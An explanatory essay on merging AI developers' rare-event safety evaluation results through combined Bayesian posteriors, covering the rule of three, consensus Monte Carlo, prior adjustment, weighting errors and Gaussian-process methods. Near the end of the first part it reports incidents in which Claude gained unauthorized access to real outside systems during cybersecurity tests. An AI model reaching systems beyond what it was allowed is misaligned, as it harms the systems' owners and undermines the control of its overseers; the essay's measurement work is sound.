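# Pooling rare-event safety results across AI developers by combining local posteriors instead of data

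## The problem and the statistics it needs

AI developers test their models for harmful behaviour by running them many times on test tasks or sample conversations and counting how often it occurs. For the worst behaviours, the count is usually tiny. A model might give instructions for a dangerous chemical, or break into a computer system without permission, once in many thousands of runs. Each developer tests its own models and cannot release the transcripts, so five developers with small counts each get a weak estimate when together they could have had a decent one.

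Pooling local posteriors is a proposed way around this problem. Each developer analyses its own results to get a *posterior*, a probability distribution that expresses what it now believes about how often the harm occurs. It sends only that distribution, or a short description of it, to a coordinator, who combines the submissions. The standard for judging any such scheme is the *merged analysis*, which a statistician would run if all the data were in one place. Medical researchers with the same problem have built several versions of the method, but nobody has yet published a direct test on AI developers' own data.

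An *event* is a test run in which the harmful outcome occurs, and the *event rate* is the probability that a single run produces one. These rates are very small, so we quote them per 100,000 runs.

### How little one developer can measure

Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A harm that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 queries would occur about 10,000 times in a billion queries, but a test of a thousand queries would have about a 99% chance of containing no cases.

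Larger tests can detect rarer failures, but they can still miss the rarest ones. OpenAI tests unreleased models by replaying recent user conversations and checking the new answers for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

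Measuring an event's rate also takes many more runs than seeing the event once. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated how many runs are needed to estimate a rate to within a given fraction of its value. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a margin of 40% either way, at 95% confidence, the usual formula requires about 240,000 runs. The most conservative of the four methods they compared requires about 340,000. A rate ten times smaller needs ten times as many. By the same formula, a developer with 20,000 runs would have a margin of error of about 140% of the rate, which is too wide to be useful. Five such developers together would reduce it to about 62%, which is still rough but usable.

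### Why the data stay apart

User privacy is one obstacle to pooling data, because the most realistic tests start from real conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) states that frontier labs cannot share private production data with one another. Use of the data is restricted even inside OpenAI. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow their data to be used for model improvement, removed identifying information first, left out enterprise customers and published only aggregate rates.

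Sharing the events themselves can be dangerous. Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give instructions for making ten chemicals and nine biological substances, and a shared archive of the successes would give those instructions to anyone who read it. Sharing can also expose trade secrets. OpenAI's graders judge whether a model deceived a user by reading its full reasoning trace, which outsiders do not get to see. Other fields have similar problems. *An inferential perspective on federated learning* (Al-Shedivat, 2021) gives patient privacy in healthcare and proprietary data in drug discovery as reasons for federated learning, which trains one model across several data holders without moving their data.

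One could avoid the problem by running every released model on the same public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four labs, using 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to release. This seems a good approach for common faults, but 10,000 runs per model are too few for rare ones. Public chats are also a poor guide to how models behave when they use tools. In a check against OpenAI's production data, prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the categories closest to tool use than for the rest. A developer also cannot run a rival's unreleased models. Much of the best evidence will therefore stay private, and the practical question is what developers can share instead.

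### From counts to a posterior

In a hypothetical example, five developers each test one model in 20,000 runs. Three see no events, one sees a single event, and one sees four.

Write θ for the event rate. If every run produces an event with probability θ, independently of the other runs, then the probability of x events in n runs is proportional to

θˣ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

This is the *binomial* model. When the observed counts are fixed and θ varies, the expression is the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed results at each possible event rate. For the developer with four events, it peaks at 4/20,000, or 20 per 100,000. For a *zero-event developer*, it is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is highest at θ = 0 and falls as θ increases.

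The *prior* is the distribution of belief about θ before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood to give the posterior. The Beta distribution is a convenient family of priors, with density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. This has the same form as the likelihood, so multiplying the two only adds exponents, and a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) treat the prior as imaginary earlier data with a events in a + b trials.

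Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally credible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, favour it for language model tests, arguing that the error bars should come from the results and not from the analyst's expectations. Winkler and colleagues object that the uniform prior is itself a strange expectation for rare events, since it puts half its probability on rates above 50%. Such rates are implausible for a harm that developers test for with 20,000 runs at a time. The five-developer example still uses the uniform prior because it keeps the arithmetic simple. The developer with four events then has a local posterior of Beta(5, 19,997), with a mean of 25 per 100,000.

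### No events, and the rule of three

A developer that sees no events in n independent runs can still calculate an upper bound on the event rate θ. The 95% upper bound is the rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events, so it solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − θ) ≈ −θ for small θ, the bound is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. No events in 20,000 runs gives a bound of about 15 per 100,000, and no events in 100,000 runs gives about 3 per 100,000.

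*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. The exact calculation gives nearly the same result. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic in reverse, noting that a true rate of 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one event in 100,000 samples. The Bayesian answer also agrees, since under a uniform prior the posterior after n clean runs is Beta(1, n + 1), and its 95th percentile is about 3/(n + 1).

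The bound depends only on the number of runs, so a small test of a very safe model produces a high one. Drug regulators apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* this can overstate how often some of them occur. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method returns a lower bound of zero, which is uninformative, whenever the sample contains no harmful output.

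Bounds also combine badly. Suppose all five developers saw no failures in their tests, so each reported an upper bound of 15 per 100,000. The merged 100,000 runs support a bound of 3 per 100,000, but any average of the five reported bounds is still 15.

The choice of prior also matters most when tests are clean. Using another common default, the *Jeffreys* prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), lowers the ceiling after 20,000 clean runs from 15 to 9.6 per 100,000. Winkler and colleagues analyzed a case in which none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The uniform prior gave a ceiling of 1.8%, and other supposedly neutral priors gave lower ceilings, some almost zero. A prior based on the known risk of the older agent gave 0.11%.

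They conclude that analysts should be candid rather than conservative, by using an honest prior and reporting the whole posterior. Their motive was partly personal, because Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three ceiling as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the posterior mean instead, under a prior informed by medical experts, gave 5.3%. The ceiling, though meant to be cautious, had made the danger look smaller. This seems to me the best reason for developers to send a coordinator posteriors rather than ceilings, since the coordinator cannot know in advance how someone will use the result.

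### Why bell-curve error bars fail

Error bars on language model evaluations, when reported, mostly rest on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The interval is the observed rate x/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of (x/n)(1 − x/n)/n. Bowyer and colleagues point out that when x is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval collapses to a single point, as if the developer had proved the harm impossible.

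| Events | Posterior (uniform prior) | Mean | 95% interval | Bell-curve interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20,000 (three developers) | Beta(1, 20,001) | 5.0 | 0.1 to 18.4 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | Beta(2, 20,000) | 10.0 | 1.2 to 27.9 | −4.8 to 14.8 |
| 4 in 20,000 | Beta(5, 19,997) | 25.0 | 8.1 to 51.2 | 0.4 to 39.6 |
| 5 in 100,000 (merged analysis) | Beta(6, 99,996) | 6.0 | 2.2 to 11.7 | 0.6 to 9.4 |

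*Means and intervals are per 100,000 runs.*

The bottom row is the target for every method of combination, with a mean of 6.0 per 100,000 and a 95% interval from about 2.2 to 11.7. Even with all the data in one place, both ends of the bell curve's interval are too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety estimate to err.

With rare events, the accuracy of bell-curve methods depends on the number of events, which here is only 0, 1 or 4, even with 20,000 runs. Bowyer and colleagues accept these methods for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but their simulations drew true rates evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) provides better evidence, computing how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate. At a true rate of 0.005, it does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592.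 The extra trial pulls the upper end of the interval for a single event just below 0.005, so every test with exactly one event now misses the true rate. For any fixed number of trials, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero.

In the five-developer setting, if the true rate were 5 per 100,000, a single developer's 95% bell-curve interval would contain it only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of tests would record no events. Combining the estimates makes the problem worse, because the usual method weights each one by its precision. The three tests with no events would get infinite weight, and the combined rate would be zero even though the tests recorded five events in total.

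### Multiplying posteriors

There is an exact way to merge, and it takes three lines. Call the five data sets D₁ to D₅. If they are independent once the event rate is given, their likelihoods multiply, and the merged posterior is

p(θ | D₁, …, D₅) ∝ p(θ) × p(D₁ | θ) × … × p(D₅ | θ)

where ∝ means "proportional to"; the missing constant is whatever makes the total probability equal one. Each developer's local posterior is

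p(θ | Dᵢ) ∝ p(θ) × p(Dᵢ | θ)

Multiplying the five local posteriors therefore gives all five likelihoods, as it should, but also five copies of the prior where the merged analysis has one. Dividing by the four surplus copies repairs this:

p(θ | D₁, …, D₅) ∝ [p(θ | D₁) × … × p(θ | D₅)] ÷ p(θ)⁴

Jonker, Pazira and Coolen (2024), in *Bayesian Federated Inference for estimating Statistical Models*, derive a more general form for hospitals that cannot merge patient records. Each centre may use a different prior. The coordinator divides by every local prior and multiplies once by the prior it wants for the merged analysis, so it must know each centre's prior.

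In the example, the uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere, so dividing by it changes nothing. Three local posteriors are proportional to (1 − θ)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, one to θ(1 − θ)¹⁹⁹⁹⁹ and one to θ⁴(1 − θ)¹⁹⁹⁹⁶. Their product is proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁵, which gives exactly the merged posterior, Beta(6, 99,996).

Nothing is lost because, under the binomial model, the number of runs and the number of events contain all the information in the data about θ. Jonker and colleagues note that the same holds across the exponential family, a broad class of models in which a few totals can replace the whole data set. In a case this simple, the developers could just send their counts, which a coordinator who knows the prior can recover from a Beta posterior anyway. Posteriors become useful in their own right when a developer's analysis does more than count events, for instance when it corrects for a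 grader's mistakes.

Al-Shedivat writes the product without the division and calls it exact, which is true only for a flat prior. Williams and colleagues smooth their zero counts with the Jeffreys prior, which is not flat. If the five developers did the same, the correct merged posterior would be Beta(5.5, 99,995.5), with a mean of 5.5 per 100,000. Multiplying without the division gives Beta(3.5, 99,993.5), with a mean of 3.5. If the prior is counted once, switching from flat to Jeffreys moves the merged mean only from 6.0 to 5.5, even though it moved a zero-event developer's ceiling by a third.

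### Where error can enter

Because the identity is exact, a pooled estimate can go wrong in only a few ways. One is the form of the summary. Rare events produce lopsided posteriors, and a developer that sends only a centre and a width discards that shape. Averaging random draws from the local posteriors also loses it. Another source of error is the *prior adjustment*, meaning any correction that stops the prior from being counted once per developer. Both errors arise in merging, and a coordinator can in principle eliminate them.

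Differing event rates are a harder problem, because they would make the merged analysis misleading too. The product above assumes the *common-rate model*, in which all five models share one θ. The example gives some reason to doubt this, because if five events fell at random among five equal developers, one developer would get four or more only about 3% of the time. That developer's own posterior has a mean of 25 per 100,000, so the merged figure of 6.0 would falsely reassure its users. The standard remedy is a *hierarchical model*, which gives each developer its own rate and links the rates through a shared distribution. Even one developer's rate may change over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single deployment than between one model and its successor, although changes to system prompts during deployment make that comparison harder to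 interpret.

Runs may also depend on one another. Shared authorship or a shared prompt lineage can invalidate the binomial model (*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*), and a language model's outputs are not always independent (*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, 2025). In an extreme case, 20,000 runs might consist of 200 prompts repeated 100 times each, with the prompt alone determining whether the event occurs. A clean test then amounts to 200 clean trials, and the ceiling is about 1,500 per 100,000 instead of 15. A developer can allow for this dependence in its own likelihood. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped around shared passages, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached the right coverage at every sample size. Dependence *between* developers is harder to handle. If all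 five use the same public prompts or the same grading model, they may share a blind spot that no local analysis can detect.

Finally, the answer depends on which results reach the coordinator. If the developer with four events stays out, the remaining four developers have one event in 80,000 runs between them, and the merged mean falls from 6.0 to 2.5 per 100,000. A developer acting in good faith can also undercount its events. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic later reviewed those and found a fourth incident, from a test run months earlier.

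## One event in a thousand trials, split among a hundred workers

Multiplying local posteriors reproduces the merged analysis exactly, but the coordinator needs each posterior as a formula. Many Bayesian analyses instead produce *draws*, which are thousands of random values of the event rate, with more credible values appearing more often. A developer whose analysis allows for grader mistakes or repeated prompts would probably have only draws to send, and the coordinator can't multiply lists of draws directly. *Bayes and Big Data* (Scott, Blocker and colleagues, 2016) proposed averaging the developers' draws instead.

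*Bayes and Big Data: The Consensus Monte Carlo Algorithm* presents a method meant to save computing time, not to protect private data. In one earlier job on internet advertising data, going from 50 machines to 500 had cut the running time only from about five hours to 2.75, because the machines spent so long communicating. In consensus Monte Carlo, each machine works alone and reports once, which is also what developers with private transcripts need. One of the method's first tests used a single rare event.

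### The algorithm

1. Split the data into S parts and give each part to one machine, called a worker.
2. Each worker samples from its local posterior, using the prior raised to the power 1/S. Multiplying S such priors together gives the original prior once.
3. The coordinator takes the first draw from every worker and averages them, then does the same with the second draws, and so on. The list of averages stands in for a sample from the merged posterior.

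If worker s has weight wₛ and its draw in a given round is θₛ, the average for that round is

θ = (w₁θ₁ + … + w_Sθ_S) ÷ (w₁ + … + w_S)

The usual weight is one divided by the variance of the worker's draws, so workers with narrower posteriors get more weight. In Miller's Harvard lecture slides, *Scaling to big data*, the analyst splits the data at random, so workers differ only by chance. AI developers' data are already split by owner, but this makes no difference under the common-rate model.

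### Why it is exact for normal posteriors

Suppose two workers have normal posteriors, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances v₁ and v₂. The product of two normal densities is another normal, with variance V and mean M given by

1/V = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂  and  M = V(μ₁/v₁ + μ₂/v₂)

The inverse-variance average of one draw from each worker is V(θ₁/v₁ + θ₂/v₂). This is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, so it is also normal, with mean M and variance V²(v₁/v₁² + v₂/v₂²) = V²(1/v₁ + 1/v₂) = V. The averages therefore have exactly the distribution we would get by multiplying the local posteriors, and the same argument works for any number of workers.

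*Product Monte Carlo* (Carlotti, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains what happens when the local posteriors are not normal. If each worker contributed one draw per round and the coordinator kept only the rounds in which all the draws agreed, their common values would follow the product of the local posteriors. Consensus Monte Carlo instead keeps every round and averages the draws. For normal posteriors with inverse-variance weights, this causes no error because the average is independent of how much the draws differ. Without normality, that is not guaranteed, and *Approximate Bayesian Fusion* (Pagani, Johansen and Roberts, 2026) states that the error can be arbitrarily large.

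Scott and his co-authors expected the method to work more widely because posteriors tend towards a normal shape as data accumulate, and because averaging often did well in their tests even when the posteriors weren't normal. The first reason is little help with rare events.

### The binomial test

The test data were 1,000 yes/no trials with a single event. Under a uniform prior, the merged posterior is Beta(2, 1000), with a mean of 0.2%. (Scott and colleagues give Beta(2, 1001), which is practically the same.) They divided the trials evenly among 100 workers, ten each, so 99 workers had no events. Each worker used a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior, and the coordinator took an equally weighted average.

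Ninety-nine of these local posteriors are concentrated near zero and far from bell-shaped. The averaged draws nevertheless came close to the merged posterior, with tails only slightly too light. By calculation, the local means average to 2/1,002, exactly the merged mean, and the standard deviation of the averaged draws is about 0.131%, against 0.141% for the merged posterior.

When every worker instead had a uniform prior, the plain average of their posterior means was about 8.4%, or 42 times too high. The 99 workers without an event each had a posterior of Beta(1, 11), with a mean of 1/12, and the remaining worker had a mean of 2/12. A uniform prior acts like one imaginary event, so the 100 workers together added 100 imaginary events to a data set with one real event.

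### The trap in the prior

Following the published algorithm exactly produces the bad result. Step 2 raises the prior to the power 1/S, which is 1/100 here. A uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere, and 1 to any power is still 1, so every worker receives a uniform prior. Scott and colleagues point out that the Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior in their successful run is not the uniform prior raised to that power.

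The two ways of merging need different prior adjustments because they add up different things. A Beta(a, b) density contains the factor θᵃ⁻¹. Multiplying densities adds the exponents, so the local value a′ must satisfy S(a′ − 1) = a − 1. Miroshnikov and Conlon (2015), in *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Non-Gaussian Posterior Distributions*, solve this to get

a′ = (a + S − 1)/S

which is 1 whenever a is 1, however many workers there are. Averaging draws adds the a's themselves, for reasons derived below. The condition becomes Sa′ = a, so a′ = a/S, or 0.01 for 100 workers.

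Miroshnikov and Conlon compared multiplying the subsets' estimated densities with plain averaging. They simulated 100,000 trials with an event rate of 0.001, split them into 10 or 20 subsets, and gave every subset a uniform prior. They scored each method by its distance from the merged posterior. A perfect match scores 0, and two similar curves that do not overlap score about 1.4. Multiplying densities scored 0.015 with 10 subsets and 0.054 with 20, while averaging scored 0.576 and 1.015. The surplus priors seem to explain most of averaging's error. With 10 subsets, averaging adds ten imaginary events where the merged analysis adds one. Against about 100 real events, the nine extra ones move the curve by almost a full standard deviation, which would produce a score of about 0.6.

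The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the five developers used the Beta(0.2, 0.2) priors that suit averaging, and the coordinator multiplied their posteriors without dividing out the priors, the merged mean would be 2.0 per 100,000 instead of 6.0. If all five tests had been clean, the product would not be a probability distribution, because the area under it near zero would be infinite.

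Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) handle the prior in a third way in *Divide-and-conquer*, which uses consensus averaging to fit a psychological model of quick decisions. They give each of their Q shards the full prior, then correct for this by weighting each averaged draw by p(θ)¹⁻Q. They call the distortion negligible when there are few shards and the prior is uninformative. That is reasonable for their data, where each condition has at least 100 trials and they expect roughly normal posteriors. The approach would fail for rare events, because under a uniform prior the correction multiplies every draw by 1 and leaves the surplus events in place.

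The priors that suit averaging also make a local posterior misleading on its own. Under Beta(0.2, 0.2), a developer with no events in 20,000 runs would get a 95% upper bound of about 5 per 100,000, a third of the rule-of-three bound. The local posterior is meant for the coordinator to combine with the others, and a developer should not quote it as its own safety estimate.

### Why the plain average worked

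When θ is small, (1 − θ)ᵝ is close to e^(−βθ). A Beta(α, β) density with large β is therefore close to

θᵅ⁻¹ e^(−βθ)

This is the form of a *Gamma* distribution with shape α and rate β, which has mean α/β. Here the shape is the number of events, real and imaginary, and the rate parameter (not to be confused with the event rate) is roughly the number of trials.

Two properties of Gamma distributions do the rest. If several independent draws have the same rate parameter, their sum is also Gamma, with that rate parameter and with a shape equal to the sum of their shapes. Dividing a Gamma draw by S multiplies its rate parameter by S. So if each of S workers has n trials and a prior shape of a/S, the plain average of their draws has

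- shape: S × (a/S) + total events = a + total events
- rate parameter: S × n = total trials

The merged posterior has the same shape and rate parameters. Equal weights are therefore right when events are rare and test sizes are equal, even if the posteriors are far from normal. The 100-worker test showed a small error because ten trials per worker are too few for the Gamma approximation to be accurate. With 20,000 runs per developer, the corresponding error in the standard deviation is well under 0.1%.

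If test sizes differ, each worker's weight should be proportional to its number of trials. Multiplying worker s's draw by nₛ/N, where N is the total number of trials, changes its rate parameter from nₛ to N. The scaled draws then all have the same rate parameter, so their shape parameters add as before. Developers would therefore need to send their trial counts along with their draws.

Scott and colleagues also tried unequal shares, giving five workers 100, 20, 20, 70 and 500 trials, with a true event rate of 1% and a Beta(0.2, 0.2) prior each. They report that the result was very similar to the merged analysis when "properly weighted". This test can hardly distinguish a good weighting rule from a bad one, because one worker held 500 of the 710 trials. If the seven expected events had been split 1, 0, 0, 1 and 5, weighting by trials would give a mean of 1.12%, the same as the merged analysis,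 and weighting by inverse variance would give 1.10%.

### How inverse-variance weights go wrong

The original 100-worker test can distinguish between them, because inverse-variance weights would have given a mean of 0.10% instead of 0.20%. The only worker to see an event has by far the widest posterior, so it would have received about 1/90 the weight of any other worker.

This matters because Scott and colleagues recommend weights of this kind for most practical problems, and another of their tests supports the recommendation. In that test, 100 workers estimated the effect of a feature present in only 104 of 10,000 observations. About a third of the workers had no observation with the feature, and roughly another third had just one. Equal weights failed badly, while inverse-variance weights did well. A worker with no information about the effect returned its very wide prior, so it received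 almost no weight.

When estimating event rates, a developer that observed no events has the narrowest posterior, because the variance of a Beta distribution shrinks as its mean approaches zero. The weighting rule treats that narrowness as extra information, although every developer ran the same number of tests.

*Comparing Consensus Monte Carlo Strategies for Distributed Bayesian Computation* (Scott, 2016) shows the same property with two workers, one with 900 events in 1,000 trials and the other with 100. Averaging their draws gave the right centre, 50%, but too narrow a spread. By calculation, the averaged draws have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, against 1.1 for the merged posterior. The centre was right only because the two workers' results were symmetric around 50% and had equal variances, and rare events lack that symmetry. *Likelihood Inflating Sampling Algorithm*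 (Entezari, Craiu and Rosenthal, 2016) also warns that yes/no data need careful weighting when the events fall unevenly among the batches.

### The five developers

In the five-developer example, splitting the uniform prior equally before averaging gives each developer a Beta(0.2, 0.2) prior. The local posterior means are then 1.0 per 100,000 for each developer with no events, 6.0 for the developer with one event and 21.0 for the developer with four. The plain average of the five means is 30/5 = 6.0, the same as in the merged analysis. The 95% interval also matches, at about 2.2 to 11.7.

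| Weights | Prior at each developer | Events 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 | All five tests clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Beta(0.2, 0.2) | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal | Uniform | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Inverse-variance | Beta(0.2, 0.2) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Inverse-variance | Uniform | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Merged analysis | Uniform, counted once | 6.0 | 1.0 |

*Means per 100,000 runs.*

Equal weights with uniform priors give 10.0, because each of the five developers' priors adds one imaginary event to the five real ones. This overestimates the rate, which is at least an error on the cautious side. The third row is more dangerous because it underestimates the rate. Each zero-event developer receives about 31% of the weight and the developer with four events receives 1.5%, so the mean falls to 1.6. Even the upper end of the 95% interval, about 5 per 100,000, is below the merged mean.

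When test sizes are equal and events are rare, inverse-variance weighting amounts to taking the harmonic mean of the developers' local means, which can never exceed their ordinary average. With correctly divided priors, the error therefore always makes the models look safer. The estimate also barely changes when one developer sees many more events. If the last developer had seen 40 events instead of four, the merged mean would rise from 6.0 to 42 per 100,000, but the inverse-variance figure would stay at about 1.6.

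The 6.8 in the fourth row is close to the correct value only because two errors nearly cancel. The surplus priors raise the estimate, and the weights lower it. When all five tests are clean, the weights are equal, so nothing offsets the priors and the estimate is five times too high. A coordinator who had checked the method only on the first set of counts might easily have approved it.

The average also depends on whether developers report rates or, as statisticians often do, the logarithms of rates. If the developers sent draws of the log rate, using Beta(0.2, 0.2) priors and equal weights, the average would correspond to about 0.26 per 100,000, because logarithms stretch out the tiny values that dominate a zero-event posterior. The coordinator should convert such draws back to plain rates before averaging.

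No general rule yet covers cases more complicated than counting. Scott notes that averaging works when the local posteriors are normal, but that nobody has established which conditions are necessary. Dividing the prior does not always help. When Scott and colleagues fitted a model built from many decision trees on 30 workers, giving every worker the full prior matched the merged analysis well, while weakening the prior made the posterior too wide. They advise trying the method on simulated data first. For AI developers, those simulations should include many cases in which most tests are clean and one is not.

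## Six ways of merging posteriors, compared on rare events

Averaging draws works for rare events only if the prior and the weights suit it, and no general rule exists for choosing them. A coordinator could instead rebuild each developer's posterior as a curve and multiply the curves, as Bayes' rule requires. Nemeth and Sherlock (2017), in *Merging MCMC Subposteriors through Gaussian-Process Approximations*, compared six methods, including both approaches, on rare events. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the usual way of producing draws from a posterior.)

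### The experiment

They simulated 10,000 yes/no trials with a true event rate of 1 in 1,000, used a Beta(2, 2) prior, and split the trials among ten batches. Each batch had about one event on average, as in the five-developer example. They then re-split the same trials at random 100 times. The posterior computed from all the trials together is the same for every split, so differences between splits come from the merging.

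The first method was consensus averaging, with weights based on the spread of each batch's draws. Three others estimate densities from the draws:

- The kernel method puts a small smooth bump on every draw, adds up the bumps to get a curve for each batch, and multiplies the ten curves.
- The semiparametric method fits a bell curve to each batch first and uses the bumps only to correct it.
- The Weierstrass sampler blurs each local posterior slightly, then favours sets of draws, one from each batch, that nearly agree.

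The last two methods use the log posterior densities that the others discard. A sampler calculates these values, up to an unknown constant, at each rate it tries. A *Gaussian process* can fit a smooth curve through them, with a margin of uncertainty wherever it has no data. Nemeth and Sherlock fitted one to 100 draws from each batch and added the ten curves, since adding log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities. GP-HMC samples from the summed curve, while GP-IS samples from a simple heavy-tailed distribution and reweights the draws to match the curve.

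The log values should help most in the tails, where there are few draws. Estimating a density from draws alone takes many draws near the rate in question, whereas with log values a single draw gives the density's exact relative height at that point. *A Bayesian Bi-Directional Splitting Framework for Variable Selection in Large Datasets* (Coats, Davies and Gupta, 2026) also describes reliance on draws alone as a potential limitation of consensus methods.

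### What they found

| Method | Kullback-Leibler divergence (×10¹) | Skew error | Spread ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus averaging | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Kernel density product | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.03 |
| Semiparametric product | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.03 | 2.80 |
| Weierstrass sampler | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| GP-HMC | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 13.08 |
| GP-IS | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 14.22 |

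*Averages over 100 splits. The label ×10¹ is Nemeth and Sherlock's own.*

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Skew error is the difference in lopsidedness between the method's result and the true merged posterior. The spread ratio compares how far the two sets of draws typically lie from the true event rate, so 1 is ideal.

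The Gaussian-process methods did best overall and were the most consistent. Their divergence had a standard deviation of 0.02 across the splits, against 0.33 for consensus averaging. Consistency matters to AI developers because their data come in only one split, so they can't average results over a hundred others.

Nemeth and Sherlock report that the four competing methods located the peak reasonably well but fitted the tail poorly. With ten events, the merged posterior has a skewness of about 0.58, so consensus averaging's skew error of 0.55 is about the same as a symmetric bell curve's.

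A safety bound depends on the tail of the posterior, and a coordinator could get the peak right and still badly understate the chance of a high rate. In the five-developer example, the merged posterior gives a probability of about 0.28% that the event rate exceeds 15 per 100,000. A bell curve with the same mean and width gives about 0.012%, which is 23 times lower.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to consensus averaging. Nemeth and Sherlock raised the prior to the power 1/10, which gives each batch a Beta(1.1, 1.1) prior. That suits methods that multiply densities, but averaging then counts 11 imaginary events across the ten batches instead of 2. The weights pull the estimate only partway back down. If ten events fell among the batches as 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the averaged draws would have a mean of about 168 per 100,000, against 120 for the merged posterior. With Beta(0.2,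 0.2) priors and equal weights, averaging would have matched the merged posterior almost exactly. The experiment is therefore good evidence against only the default version of averaging. The real advantage of the Gaussian-process methods is that the coordinator doesn't need to know the right adjustment.

The Gaussian-process methods did less well when the posterior was close to a bell curve. In a simulation of internet clicks, Nemeth and Sherlock estimated the effects of five features from 10,000 observations on ten machines. Consensus averaging had a divergence of 0.03 and took about 0.01 seconds, while GP-HMC had a divergence of 0.62 and took 261 seconds. The spread ratio favoured GP-HMC, at 0.75 against 0.16 for consensus averaging. Nemeth and Sherlock judged that all the methods did equally well. Consensus averaging at least seems good enough here.

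A large total data set does not guarantee such well-behaved posteriors. Trojan, Fearnhead and Nemeth (2024) point out in *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC* that each part may still hold too little data. The kernel method did worst on skew with about one event per batch, although multiplying estimated densities had worked well for Miroshnikov and Conlon with about ten events per subset.

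### A second round at common rates

The coordinator can't simply add the log values from the first round, because each developer's draws fall at different rates. Nemeth and Sherlock fix this with a second exchange:

1. The coordinator merges the first submissions by any method, which produces a list of plausible event rates.
2. It sends the same list to every developer.
3. Each developer calculates its log posterior at every rate on the list and returns the values.
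4. The coordinator adds the values for each rate, which gives the exact merged log posterior there, up to a constant. It then reweights the list by the ratio of the exact density to the first-round approximation.

Suppose the list in the five-developer example includes 5, 10 and 15 per 100,000. With uniform priors, the developers would return these values, shown relative to the value at 5:

| Developer | 5 | 10 | 15 |
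|---|---|---|---|
| No events (each of three) | 0 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| One event | 0 | −0.31 | −0.90 |
| Four events | 0 | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| Sum over all five | 0 | −1.53 | −4.51 |

After conversion back from logarithms, the merged posterior is about 22% as high at 10 per 100,000 as it is at 5, and about 1% as high at 15. These ratios match those in the merged analysis, and the match does not depend on how lopsided the local posteriors are.

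Nemeth and Sherlock report that the second round improved all the competing methods, but their printed figures only partly support this. Consensus averaging's skew error fell from 0.55 to 0.06, and its spread ratio fell from 1.51 to 1.02. The kernel method's skew error fell from 1.00 to 0.14, but the Weierstrass sampler's rose from 0.14 to 0.28.

After exact reweighting, the printed divergences rose for every method, from 0.33 to 0.66 for consensus averaging and from 0.09 to 0.80 for GP-HMC. It seems unlikely that reweighting would make GP-HMC nine times worse when it was already close to the truth. If the second set of figures was printed on a scale ten times larger, the corrected values would be about 0.07 and 0.08, and every method would have improved, which would match the text. A labelling mistake therefore seems likely.

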